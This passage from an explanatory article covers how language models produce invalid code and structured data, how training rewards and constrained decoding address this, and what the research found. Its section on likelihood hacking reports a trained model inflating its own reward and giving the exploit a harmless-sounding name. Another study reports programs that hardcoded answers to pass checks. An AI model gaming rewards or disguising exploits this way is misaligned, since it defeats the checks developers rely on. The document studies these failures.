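All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Random guesses would hardly ever coincide like this. Of the shared names, 54 are a single edit away from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the wrong names from the same sources, such as tutorials that call a package by an informal name, or that they extended a naming convention too far. For example, programs built with the web framework Ember often import `@ember/service`, but Ember ships that module inside its main package, so there is no package of that name to install.

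The shared names seem to come from a real pattern that led the models to wrong answers, whereas the birthdays behind the singleton-rate bound are blind guesses.

Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%, and 127 shared names. They overcounted mainly because they used package lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages, and because they treated the name in an import statement as the name of a package. The two can differ. For example, `import yaml` loads a package that PyPI lists as PyYAML, so a checker that looks for a package called "yaml" can reject correct code. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that had existed all along, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

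The new study took its questions from an earlier one by Spracklen and colleagues, which tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In that study, an average of 5.2% of the commercial models' package mentions were invented, compared with 21.7% for the open-weight models. The best of the 16, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%, almost the same as the best model in 2026. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new study, now has about the same rate as the commercial ones.

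The comparison has weaknesses. Churilov did not apply the new corrections to the older published rates. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look too low. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the study did not cover agents that can search for a package before naming it.

Invented names are also a security risk for developers who install packages without checking who published them.

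### Does checkability explain why models are good at code?

Despite these errors, writing code is one of the things language models do best. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems in Python projects, and a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports success rates on this benchmark from 64.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. If training rewards plausibility and code must be strictly valid, this success needs an explanation.

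Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that code's strict rules make it easier to learn. Prose contains many half-broken examples because a clumsy sentence still communicates something, whereas a program with a missing bracket doesn't run. Code errors are also local, since a type error points to a particular line. And a sorting function works the same way in a web server as in a data pipeline, so what a model learns from one project applies in others. In Zhao's view, compilers and tests also provide an independent check that few other subjects have. Developers can use it to filter training data, test programs by running them, and reward models for working code.

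Much of this is compatible with the argument about plausibility. Zhao accepts that next-token training shows a model no programs labelled as invalid. But before programmers publish their code, they correct the errors the compiler reports, so most code in the training data obeys the rules and a plausible continuation is usually valid.

Checkability can't fully explain which rules models break. Cangjie and Gleam have compilers that check types as Java's does, yet models that wrote good Java failed at both. A single lookup can show whether a package exists, yet the five models in Churilov's study invented the package in about one of every 20 to 28 mentions. A check helps only if somebody applies it to the training data, to outputs during training, or to the finished output. For widely used languages, models benefit from both a strict check and millions of programs that have already passed it.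 Zhao's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much the check and the programs each contribute.

### What users see when an agent runs the compiler

In many coding agents, a tool compiles the code the model writes, and the model receives the error messages and tries again. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026) recorded the builds before and after this process. Eight models, all in the same agent software, made 153 changes to mobile apps, with up to five rounds of repair after a failed build. The models saw only the compiler's messages, not the tests of the app's behaviour. The table shows four of the models.

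| Model | First build succeeds | Final build succeeds | App does what the task asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 87.6% | 98.9% | 57.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.1% | 98.0% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 100.0% | 52.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.3% | 94.8% | 48.4% |

Every app that DeepSeek V4 Pro finished this way built successfully, although more than a third failed to build at first. But nearly half of the finished apps did not do what the task asked.

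Compiler feedback removes some kinds of errors better than others. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), access to a compiler reduced references to undefined names by 86.8% and syntax errors by 75.5%, but reduced cases of writing in the wrong programming language by only 43.6%. For a syntax error, the compiler's message includes the line to fix.

Nogueira and colleagues found a similar difference with mostly older and smaller models, which had up to two more tries after a failure. When the error was one that usually needs a single small edit, such as a missing import, the models reached a fully correct program 12% to 15% of the time. They did so 7.8% of the time for incompatible types and 5.3% for undeclared variables, where a repair depends on how the rest of the program uses the value.

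The extra attempts also cost money. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the best agent for Cangjie solved more problems than any single prompt but used 10 to 120 times as many tokens.

Compile errors make up a smaller share of stronger models' failures. *RoadmapBench* (2026) sorted the failures of agents upgrading existing software. Build errors accounted for 55 of GPT-5.4's 214 failures, 25 of Claude Opus 4.6's 162, and only 5 of Claude Opus 4.7's 136. Most of Opus 4.7's failures were faulty or missing features. These are harder for a user to notice than a failed build, because the program compiles and nothing reports an error.

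## Does fine-tuning or reinforcement learning change what is rewarded?

The failure rates for data formats and code come from models that developers had trained further after pretraining. Some of this later training keeps the cross-entropy loss and so still rewards resemblance to example text. Other methods score whole outputs, and if a validator supplies the score, training penalises invalid outputs directly.

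### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the tokens of each response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, and only the examples change. A developer may use a validator to choose the examples, but the model then trains only on the ones that pass.

Fine-tuning can quickly correct a frequent error. Suppose a model starts nearly every data record with a code fence, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Verma's tests, and gives an opening bracket a probability of only 0.001. A training record that starts with a bracket then has a loss of 6.9 nats at its first token, so training soon makes the bracket more likely. An error in 1% of outputs adds only about 0.01 nats per record, so further examples do little to correct it.

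Fine-tuning also needs valid examples, which can be hard to get. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, gathered about 40,000 real JSON schemas, many long and deeply nested. Neither automatic generators nor language models gave them enough valid records for the complex schemas.

### Preference training

Preference training rewards what a judge prefers. The judge, either a person or another model, compares two outputs for the same prompt, and training makes outputs like the preferred one more probable. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such methods reduce some false statements, including conspiracy theories. But a judge who only reads the outputs can miss format errors, such as the fields that were slightly too long in Verma's tests.

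A developer can instead use a program to choose the preferred output. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, did this with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, on the task of writing recipes as JSON. For each prompt, they paired a valid output with an invalid one and trained the model to prefer the valid one. Structural accuracy, their overall score for form, was 65.4% with supervised fine-tuning, 82.5% with preference training, and 89.7% with reinforcement learning.

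This is weak evidence because it covers a single task. The reinforcement learning reward also gave extra points for wrapping the record in a Markdown code fence, which was the most common error in Verma's tests. A fence can be good formatting or a fatal error, depending on the program that reads the output.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In reinforcement learning with a checker, the model writes whole outputs and a program scores them. Training tries to maximise the average score:

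```
J(q) = average of R(x, y) over prompts x and outputs y written by the model q
```

If the reward R is 1 when the validator accepts an output and 0 when it rejects it, the expected reward J is 1 − ε, where ε is the total probability of invalid outputs. Lowering ε from 1% to zero raises J by 0.01 and lowers the cross-entropy loss by about 0.01 nats. However, the loss for a document can also include hundreds of nats for choices unrelated to validity, while this reward depends only on validity. Cross-entropy training also uses existing text, so the model's own errors never appear in it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the outputs, and training makes the rejected ones less probable.

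Suppose the model writes four records for the customer who wants three pens. They are identical up to `"qty":` and then differ:

| Record | Next token | Validator | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"qty":3` with `"total":7.50` | `3` | Accepts | 1 | +2/3 |
| `"qty":2` with `"total":5.00` | `2` | Accepts | 1 | +2/3 |
| `"qty":"3"` with `"total":7.50` | `"` | Rejects | 0 | −2/3 |
| `"qty":03` with `"total":7.50` | `0` | Rejects | 0 | −2/3 |

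The advantage is a record's reward minus the average reward of the other three, a formula that Lu and colleagues also use. Training changes the weights to make records with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Because the four advantages sum to zero, their effects cancel on the tokens that all four records share. At the quantity, the update makes `3` and `2` more probable relative to the quotation mark and `0`.

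Cross-entropy training on the correct record, by contrast, makes `3` more probable and pushes down every other token in proportion to its current probability. If `2` and the quotation mark are equally probable, it pushes them down equally, although `2` gives a wrong number and the quotation mark a wrong type. The validator's reward does penalise the wrong type, but it is the same for two pens and three pens.

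If every record in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. When ε is 1%, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight. It also happens when a schema is so hard that every attempt fails. Lu and colleagues therefore give partial credit based on the share of an output's tokens that are correct.

Many versions of this training also subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current model and the model before this stage. The penalty discourages the model from writing the same safe record for every email, but it also keeps some invalid outputs possible. If valid outputs earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, maximising this objective divides the original model's odds of an invalid output by e^(1/β). With β at 0.2, for example, ε falls from 10% to about 0.07%.

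### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues also argue that benchmarks can reinforce guessing after pretraining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never less than the zero points for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way, and only the tenth could give any credit for abstaining. If developers train and select models to do well on such tests, they favour models that guess. A search tool does not remove this incentive, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores at least as well as abstaining.

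As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

```
p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)
```

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the target t. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

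Kalai and colleagues discuss questions and answers, but the same arithmetic applies to a field in a data record. Suppose a customer's email doesn't mention a price, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of matching the shop's price. The table compares that guess with `null`, JSON's value for "nothing here":

| What the reward checks | Average reward for the guess | Reward for `null` |
|---|---|---|
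| A schema that requires a number | 1 | 0 |
| A schema that allows a number or `null` | 1 | 1 |
| The shop's price, right or wrong | 0.3 | 0 |
| The shop's price, with 1 point off for a wrong number | −0.4 | 0 |

Under the original order schema, guessing a price carries no risk, because the validator accepts any non-negative number. Allowing `null` lets the model leave the price open, but a reward based on the schema alone doesn't favour `null` over a guess. The developer also has to penalise wrong values, or use an answer key that lists `null` wherever the email contains no price.

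### What schema rewards achieve

Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with their partial-credit validator and a learned reward model, then tested it on 3,746 schemas held out of training. For a quarter of these schemas, any record that satisfied the schema counted as a success. For the rest, the record also had to match a format described in words, such as a strong password, or include a particular string full of characters that JSON must escape.

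| Model | Complex schemas | Formats described in words | Characters to escape | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 33.1% | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 74.6% | 46.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 84.5% | 61.6% | 37.1% | 61.1% |

The two training methods used different data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference between them. On a separate test of calling software tools, reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised fine-tuning for the 8B model (70.1% to 52.7%) but lower for a 3B model (57.0% to 64.1%).

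In a shorter experiment with the 3B model, a pass-or-fail reward raised the overall score from 28.5% to 31.2%, and partial credit raised it to 35.6%. The largest gain, to 44.9%, came from letting the model reason about the structure in comments as it filled in the record. The validator ignored these comments.

In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* described training models to understand complicated schemas and constraining their output during generation. With both in place, a new version of GPT-4o followed complex schemas in 100% of OpenAI's tests, while an older GPT-4 model scored below 40%. We can't tell from these scores how much the training contributed, because the models also differed in age and in whether their output was constrained.

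In Verma's prompt-only tests two years later, GPT-4o failed in 16.0% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.5%. Training, including any schema training OpenAI has added since, has greatly reduced prompt-only failures but hasn't eliminated them.

### When form improves more than content

Developers often combine a reward for form with one for content. Form is easier to get right, so the total can rise while the content hardly improves. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, observed this when they trained two models to write Python. They compared several rewards:

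- a format reward, for output from which a program can extract code
- a syntax reward, for code that parses
- a static-checking reward, based on a tool that looks for likely faults without running the code
- a test reward, for the share of tests the code passes

When they combined rewards, the format and syntax scores quickly rose to near their maximum, while the test score stayed low and erratic. The next table shows how many problems the models solved on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of three benchmarks. A problem counted as solved only if three separate solutions all passed every test.

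| Reward in training | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9% | 3.6% |
| Syntax only | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Static checking only | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| Format and tests | 8.9% | 8.7% |

Adding a format reward to the test reward hurt DiffuCoder and helped Dream-Coder. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that an easy reward helps when a model passes too few tests to learn from, but interferes with learning when the tests already provide a useful signal. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which fill in a whole program over many steps instead of writing it from left to right, so the size of these effects may not carry over to next-token models.

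Other researchers divide the reward between form and content differently. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), eight of the nine parts of the reward check form, and a language model judges the content for the ninth. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) lowers the maximum contribution of the format reward from 3 to 2 during training, to shift the emphasis towards calling the right tools. The JSON reward in *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) compares keys and values with a correct record, so it covers content too, but the "schema" reward in *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) checks only that the output has a field called `selection`, and separate rewards cover the rest. A developer who reads that a model had schema training therefore still needs to find out what the reward measured.

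In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to solve school maths problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language that is rare in training data. They rewarded the models for putting the code and the query between the right tags, and for writing programs that gave the right answer when an interpreter ran them.

With the standard method, the share of problems that the 7B model solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 63.7% to 71.4%, then fell to 66.7% as training continued. Pennino and colleagues attribute this to the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which held the model too close to its starting point. After they removed the penalty and added a reward that accounted for length, the model reached 88.2%. The same approach raised success in Lisp, another less common language, from 57.2% to 87.6%. So an interpreter can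 partly make up for missing examples in a rare language.

However, the reward accidentally included a way to abstain. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −1, a syntax error −0.5, and a program that ran out of time only −0.1. A program with a probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so if p is below 45%, a program that never finishes would score better.

The interpreter also checked only the final answer. Pennino and colleagues found programs that contained the final number instead of calculating it, and these passed if the number was right. Smaller models often wrote fixed values into their code instead of general rules.

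### Training with the format already enforced

If software enforces the format during training, the reward can focus on content. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with constrained decoding, which blocked every token that would leave no valid completion. All the sampled outputs were valid, so a reward for validity would have given them all the same score, and the models would have learned nothing from it.

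Their reward didn't require correct answers either. It combined two scores from a frozen copy of the original model: how probable the output was given the input, and how probable the input was given the output. The second score favours outputs that retain information from the input. Without it, training tends towards generic outputs that would suit almost any input.

The tasks were translating English into written sign-language notation, sorting scientific abstracts into categories, and listing the names in a text. Across three model sizes, training improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over the same models using constrained greedy decoding. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 22.8 points, with only one training run per setting. The combined reward beat the untrained model in all nine settings. Using either score alone as the reward could make results worse, and the second score alone lowered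 the 8B model's result on names from 75.2 to 59.7.

Greedy choice is also a weak baseline. On names, the untrained 8B model scored 85.7 with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and picks the most probable one at the end. The trained model scored 78.7 with greedy choice and 80.1 with beam search. The training is specific to one grammar, so a developer who changes the grammar has to train the model again.

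In GrammarRL, the constraint makes the outputs valid. The reward still measures a form of plausibility, and training never compares an output with the right answer.

### Programs that inflated their own scores

In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) show how a model can raise its reward without doing the task. They trained Qwen3 4B to write small statistical programs describing how the results of three coin flips might have come about. The reward was the log-probability that the program gave to the actual results, as estimated by a separate tool.

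Three flips have eight possible outcomes. In a proper statistical model, the probabilities of these outcomes add up to one, so no log-probability can be above zero. But PyMC, the software library the programs used, lets a program add any amount to its own score. Statisticians have legitimate uses for this feature, and the prompt listed it among the permitted tools.

By the fifth training step, one of the eight programs checked in each of two runs failed to normalise, meaning its probabilities did not add up to one. The highest rewards were between 7 and 20 nats, and training capped them at 20. A log-probability of 7 would mean a probability of about 1,100. Some programs gave an extra term a harmless-sounding name such as "regularisation", a standard statistical technique.

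When training ended after fewer than 30 steps, the function that adds to the score appeared in only 4.6% of working programs in one run and 3.6% in the other. Untrained models used exploits of any kind in under 1% of programs.

Next-token training also measures log-probability, but a language model can't inflate it in this way, because the network's final step scales the token probabilities so that they add up to one. Karwowski and colleagues give statistical programs a similar guarantee by restricting the language the programs are written in. A program must use each data point exactly once, may not add arbitrary amounts to its score, and may not add distributions together without rescaling them. They prove that every program in this language normalises. Maximising the reward is then the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source of the data and the program's model,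 as next-token training does for text.

A practical checker for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a selected set and accepted a legitimate program. It could still miss exploits that a language model finds while training against it, and a complete check is impossible because Python code can change its own objects while it runs. The restrictions also don't suit every legitimate statistical model. In a survey of 1,163 published models in Stan, a stricter statistical language, 62% fitted the rules with at most minor changes.

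Restricting the language worked because normalisation has an exact definition. A user's intent usually doesn't, so developers rely on tests. In *SpecCoder*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat tests as only an approximate signal because they may not cover every requirement. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write specifications, which are formal statements of what a program must do. To be accepted, a specification had to compile, give the right verdict on test cases and pass review by several language models. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a 27B model succeeded within four attempts on 84.3% of problems, up from 14.3%.

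Wang and colleagues also had experts review 300 problems from their dataset, all of which had passed the same kinds of checks. The experts found errors in 21. Each problem had two versions of its specification, one to state the requirement and one to run on the test cases. In nine problems, the two versions agreed but contained the same misunderstanding of the task.

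## How does constrained decoding guarantee a valid form?

Training can make invalid outputs rare, but it leaves every token possible at every step. Constrained decoding changes the generation loop without changing the model. Before each token is chosen, software blocks every token that would make a valid output impossible.

### The masking loop

The method depends on a test for valid prefixes, the partial outputs that can still become valid. For a format L, Mündler and colleagues define the set of all its valid prefixes:

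```
Lᵖ = every string s for which some string s′ puts s + s′ in L
```

The string s′ may be empty, so a complete valid output is also a valid prefix. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty output s.
2. Run the model to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. For each ordinary token t, test whether s + t is a valid prefix. Allow the end token only if s is already a complete valid output.
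4. Set the probability of every token that failed to zero. Divide the other probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Choose a token. If it is the end token, stop. Otherwise append it to s and return to step 2.

The list of allowed and blocked tokens from step 3 is called the mask. Step 5 works with greedy choice, sampling or beam search, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out.

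Mündler and colleagues use a variant that chooses a token first and tests it afterwards. If the token fails, the software sets its probability to zero and chooses again from the rest. This gives the same result with fewer tests, which helps when each test is slow. Choosing again doesn't require another run of the model, and the number of repeated choices can't exceed the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

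### Six steps on the order record

The table shows the loop at six points in the record for three pens. The probabilities are invented. In this example, the software writes the fields in the schema's order, leaves out optional spaces and allows whole numbers only in their plain form, which keeps the table short.

| End of the output so far | Model's probabilities | Blocked | Probabilities after the mask |
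|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | code fence 0.70, `{"` 0.24, `{` 0.06 | code fence | `{"` 0.80, `{` 0.20 |
| `"sku":"4006381333931` | `","` 0.72, `,` 0.20, `"` 0.08 | `,` | `","` 0.90, `"` 0.10 |
| `"qty":` | `3` 0.54, `"` 0.30, `0` 0.10, `2` 0.06 | `"` and `0` | `3` 0.90, `2` 0.10 |
| `"qty":3` | `,"` 0.76, `}` 0.20, `,` 0.04 | `}` | `,"` 0.95, `,` 0.05 |
| `"total":7.50` | `}` 0.90, end token 0.10 | end token | `}` 1.00 |
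| `"total":7.50}` | end token 0.60, `Let` 0.40 | `Let` | end token 1.00 |

The mask forces this model to start with a bracket. Otherwise, it would start with a code fence 70% of the time, which was the most common error in Verma's tests.

Several of these tokens cover more than one symbol of the grammar. The token `{"` contains the opening bracket and the quotation mark that begins the first field name. The token `","` closes the product code, separates the two fields and opens the next name. Both pass because the test checks the characters of the whole partial output and doesn't require a token to match a single symbol.

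In the fourth row, a closing bracket would produce valid JSON, but the schema also requires a price and a total, so no valid record starts that way. In the third row, the mask allows `2` because a record for two pens is valid, even though the customer asked for three.

### Why every finished output is valid

The proof is an induction on the number of tokens:

- The empty string is a valid prefix, provided that the format contains at least one string.
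- If s is a valid prefix, the loop appends t only when s + t is also a valid prefix. Every partial output is therefore a valid prefix.
- The loop stops only at the end token, and the mask allows the end token only when s is in L. Every finished output is therefore valid.

The last check alone would keep invalid outputs from finishing. The prefix checks keep the loop from getting stuck. Any valid prefix has some completion s′. If s′ is empty, the end token is allowed. Otherwise, at least the token for the first character of s′ passes the test, because vocabularies include all common single characters as tokens.

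This proof does not depend on the model's size, training or prompt. Even a network with random weights would produce only valid records under the mask, though their contents would be nonsense.

The proof doesn't show that the loop ever stops. JSON allows any amount of space between symbols, so a model can add spaces forever without making the output invalid. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that this can happen in JSON mode, an older setting that enforces JSON's syntax but no schema. If the prompt doesn't ask for JSON, the model may write blank space until it reaches the token limit.

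### Why an ordinary parser can't do the test

A parser determines whether a finished text is in L, but the loop must check whether an unfinished text is in Lᵖ. A parser rejects `{"sku":"4006` because it is not JSON, even though it is a valid start. If step 3 used a parser with the order schema, it would block every normal token at the first decoding step.

A type checker also rejects a program that breaks off after `parseInt(num`, even though `.toString())` and a few more characters would complete it. Mündler and colleagues therefore rule out ordinary parsers and type checkers for checking unfinished programs.

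An incremental parser can do the job. It reads the output piece by piece, keeps its internal state and reports what may come next.

### Finite-state machines and stacks

For simple patterns, the prefix test needs very little memory. The product code in the order schema must have exactly 13 digits, so the software only has to count the digits read so far. A finite-state machine with 14 states, numbered 0 to 13, can do this. The token `400` moves the machine from state 0 to state 3. In state 11 the mask blocks the same token, because it would bring the total to 14 digits.

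With so few states, the software can test the whole vocabulary in each state before generation begins and store 14 masks, one per state. During generation it only looks up the mask for the current state. Outlines, an open-source library that OpenAI lists among its inspirations, uses finite-state machines this way.

A fixed number of states can't handle unlimited nesting. OpenAI gives the example of a web page made of components, each of which may contain more components of the same kind. To close them all correctly, the software has to track how many are open, and that number has no upper limit. OpenAI therefore converts each schema into a context-free grammar, which allows such nesting.

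The usual machine for such a grammar is a pushdown automaton, a finite-state machine with a stack. It adds an entry to the stack when a bracket opens and removes the top entry when the bracket closes. Suppose an order can hold several items, and the output so far is `{"items":[{"qty":3`. The stack has entries for an object, a list inside it, and another object inside the list. Under JSON's grammar, `}` may come next but `]` may not, because the inner object is still open.

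A single token can also close several levels. The token `}]}` passes here because it closes all three in the right order, but the mask has to block it after `{"qty":3` alone. The top of the stack is an open object in both cases, so the software has to check further down the stack to tell them apart. This makes it harder to prepare masks in advance.

### Tokens that don't line up with the grammar

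People write grammars in terms of characters or symbols such as numbers and names, but models generate tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* therefore split the text in the grammar's rules into tokens. However, most strings can be split in several ways. For example, `[[[` can be one token, three single brackets, or a pair and a single bracket. A token-level grammar may recognise only one of these, and the mask then blocks the others even though they spell the same valid text. The paper's workaround was to put spaces between the brackets, which it describes as unprincipled.

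Software can avoid this problem by feeding each token's characters through the machine one at a time, so a valid text passes however it is split into tokens. Mündler and colleagues define their type-checking machine over characters.

A second difficulty is that most parsers first group characters into symbols, and one token can contain the end of one symbol, all of the next and the start of a third. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier tool, SynCode, considered only the first two symbols in each token, which was fast but let some invalid tokens through. The induction proof requires every test in step 3 to be exact, so it doesn't apply to such a tool.

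### Making the test fast enough

A simple implementation runs the parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the Qwen models' 151,000 and Gemma 3's 262,000. A 1,000-token record from Gemma 3 would need 262 million parser runs. The delay is most noticeable with small models, because they otherwise run quickly.

Li and colleagues group the existing shortcuts into three kinds:

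- Some tools use shared beginnings. If `}` fails, then `}]` and `}]}` must fail too.
- Some test groups of tokens together. If a number is allowed, tokens that form the same sequence of symbols, such as `3` and `47`, can share one test.
- Some sort the tokens in advance for each parser state. Many are always allowed or always blocked in that state, so only those that depend on the rest of the stack need a test during generation.

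All three can still require many tests in the worst case. Li and colleagues remove these tests from the generation loop. They prove that for any token, a finite-state machine can recognise exactly the stacks on which that token is allowed. Their software builds such a machine for each token and merges the machines into one. During generation, the merged machine reads the stack once and returns the complete mask, so the time per step no longer depends on vocabulary size.

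In their experiments, this produced masks up to 700 times faster than earlier methods for complex programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON with a schema. Models generated text almost as fast as they did without a mask. Preparation takes little time for simple grammars but can take a long time for complex ones. A developer who plans to use a complex grammar only a few times may spend more time on preparation than the faster masks save.

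Preparation time also matters for agents, which may have hundreds of software tools, each with its own schema. XGrammar, a widely used open-source engine, prepares a store of masks when it compiles a grammar. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), a paper by the engine's developers, reports that the new version compiles grammars for 10 to 500 tools up to 80 times faster than the old one. Part of the gain comes from reuse, since nearly half of the structures in a set of 50 tool schemas were repeats. Another part comes from a compact rule for repetition in lists. The old version's preparation time grew in proportion to a list's maximum length. On complex schemas, the new rule reduced preparation from 534 to 5.37 milliseconds.

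Servers can also do some of the remaining work while the model runs, so that it adds less delay. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. XGrammar-2 can compute the masks for the drafted tokens on the CPU while the main model runs on the GPU.

Commercial services store the compiled grammar, so the main delay comes with the first request. In 2024, OpenAI said that a new schema typically took under 10 seconds to process and a complex one up to a minute. At Anthropic, compilation fails if it takes longer than 180 seconds, according to *Structured outputs*, a page in its developer documentation. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

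Optional fields enlarge the grammar especially quickly. According to Anthropic, each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, because the grammar must allow for records with and without it. A request may contain at most 24 optional fields. If no two combinations could share any structure, 24 optional fields would produce about 16.8 million cases.

### Equivalent grammars can differ greatly in cost

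The way a developer writes a grammar also affects speed. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, compare two grammars for strings of the letters a and b:

```
Grammar A:   S → a S  |  b S  |  (nothing)
Grammar B:   S → S S  |  a  |  b
```

Grammar A describes a string as one letter followed by the rest. Grammar B describes it as a single letter or as two shorter strings joined. If B also has a rule that produces the empty string, both grammars accept the same strings.

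Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same language always produce the same masks. A mask depends only on which strings can be completed, which is a property of the language. A developer can therefore rewrite a slow grammar without changing what the model is allowed to write.

The two grammars require very different amounts of computation, however. Grammar A allows only one analysis of any string, and the work per letter stays constant. Grammar B can divide a string anywhere, which gives 5 analyses for four letters and 4,862 for ten. Software that keeps a compact record of all these analyses has to add 499,500 entries when it reads the thousandth letter, bringing the total to about 167 million.

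The work is unnecessary in this example because every string of these letters is valid and the mask never blocks any. Alpay and Senturk also prove that no software that preserves every analysis can avoid this kind of growth on certain small grammars, though software that keeps only what it needs for the mask might. For someone writing a grammar by hand, the safe choice is to define a list as one item followed by the rest of the list, as grammar A does.

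### From grammars to types

Nearly all the compile errors that Mündler and colleagues counted in TypeScript came from failed type checks, so a mask based on syntax alone would have prevented few of them. In the unfinished program containing `parseInt(num`, such a mask blocks only the semicolon, one of the four bad continuations.

A context-free grammar can't express rules about names and types in general, because whether a name is allowed depends on what the program declared earlier. Mündler and colleagues instead built a prefix automaton, which follows the syntax as a parser does but also records in each state the declared names, their types and the type required at the current position. They designed it so that every state it can reach leads to some complete program with correct types. A partial program passes the test if the automaton has at least one state left after reading it.

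The hard part is deciding whether an unfinished expression can still become the required type. After `parseInt(num`, the automaton handles this in four steps:

1. The earlier declaration shows that `num` is a number, and `parseInt` requires a string as its first argument. The expression can't end here.
2. The software searches a graph in which each point is a type and each link is an operation that turns one type into another.
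3. From "number", the member `.toString` leads to a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to "string", so the search has found a route.
4. The automaton therefore allows `.toString` and blocks `, 10)`, along with the other three bad continuations.

CodeLlama 34B, which had chosen `, 10)` without the mask, now chose `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

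Mündler and colleagues tested the method on the same six models and TypeScript problems they had used to measure compile errors. When the models wrote new functions or translated existing ones, the mask cut compile errors by more than half. The number of functionally correct programs rose by 3.5% on one of these tasks and 5.5% on the other. These are relative gains, so a model that had solved 60% of the problems would now solve about 62% to 63%. When the models had to repair code that didn't compile, the number of correct repairs rose by 37% on average.

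The gains in correctness are small for new functions and translations because most of those programs already compiled. Repair tasks start with broken code, so the mask has many more errors to fix.

If the automaton matches the compiler, a finished program can't contain a type error. The remaining compile errors therefore probably came from programs the models never finished, or from differences between the automaton and the compiler. The automaton also covers only part of TypeScript, so a model constrained by it can't use the language's other features, even where they would be valid.

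### What the main providers enforce

Masking needs the model's probabilities at every step, which companies with closed models don't usually share in full. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* therefore concluded in 2023 that outside developers couldn't apply its method to OpenAI's models. The companies now apply the masks themselves. OpenAI began in August 2024. Anthropic followed with a public test in November 2025 and a general release in February 2026, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Google also promises in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* that outputs will follow the schema.

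According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement, the new GPT-4o followed 93% of the complex schemas in the company's test with training alone, and the mask accounted for the remaining seven percentage points.

All three companies support only part of JSON Schema. The table compares the order schema with the features listed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's *Structured outputs*:

| Rule in the order schema | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
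|---|---|---|---|
| All four fields present, with the right types | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| No other fields | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Quantity at least 1, amounts not negative | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
| Product code of thirteen digits | Supported | Supported | Not listed |

Anthropic returns an error if a schema contains an unsupported feature. A developer could remove the minimum quantity from the schema and check the quantity in the response instead. Some of Anthropic's programming tools can adapt a schema and then validate the response.

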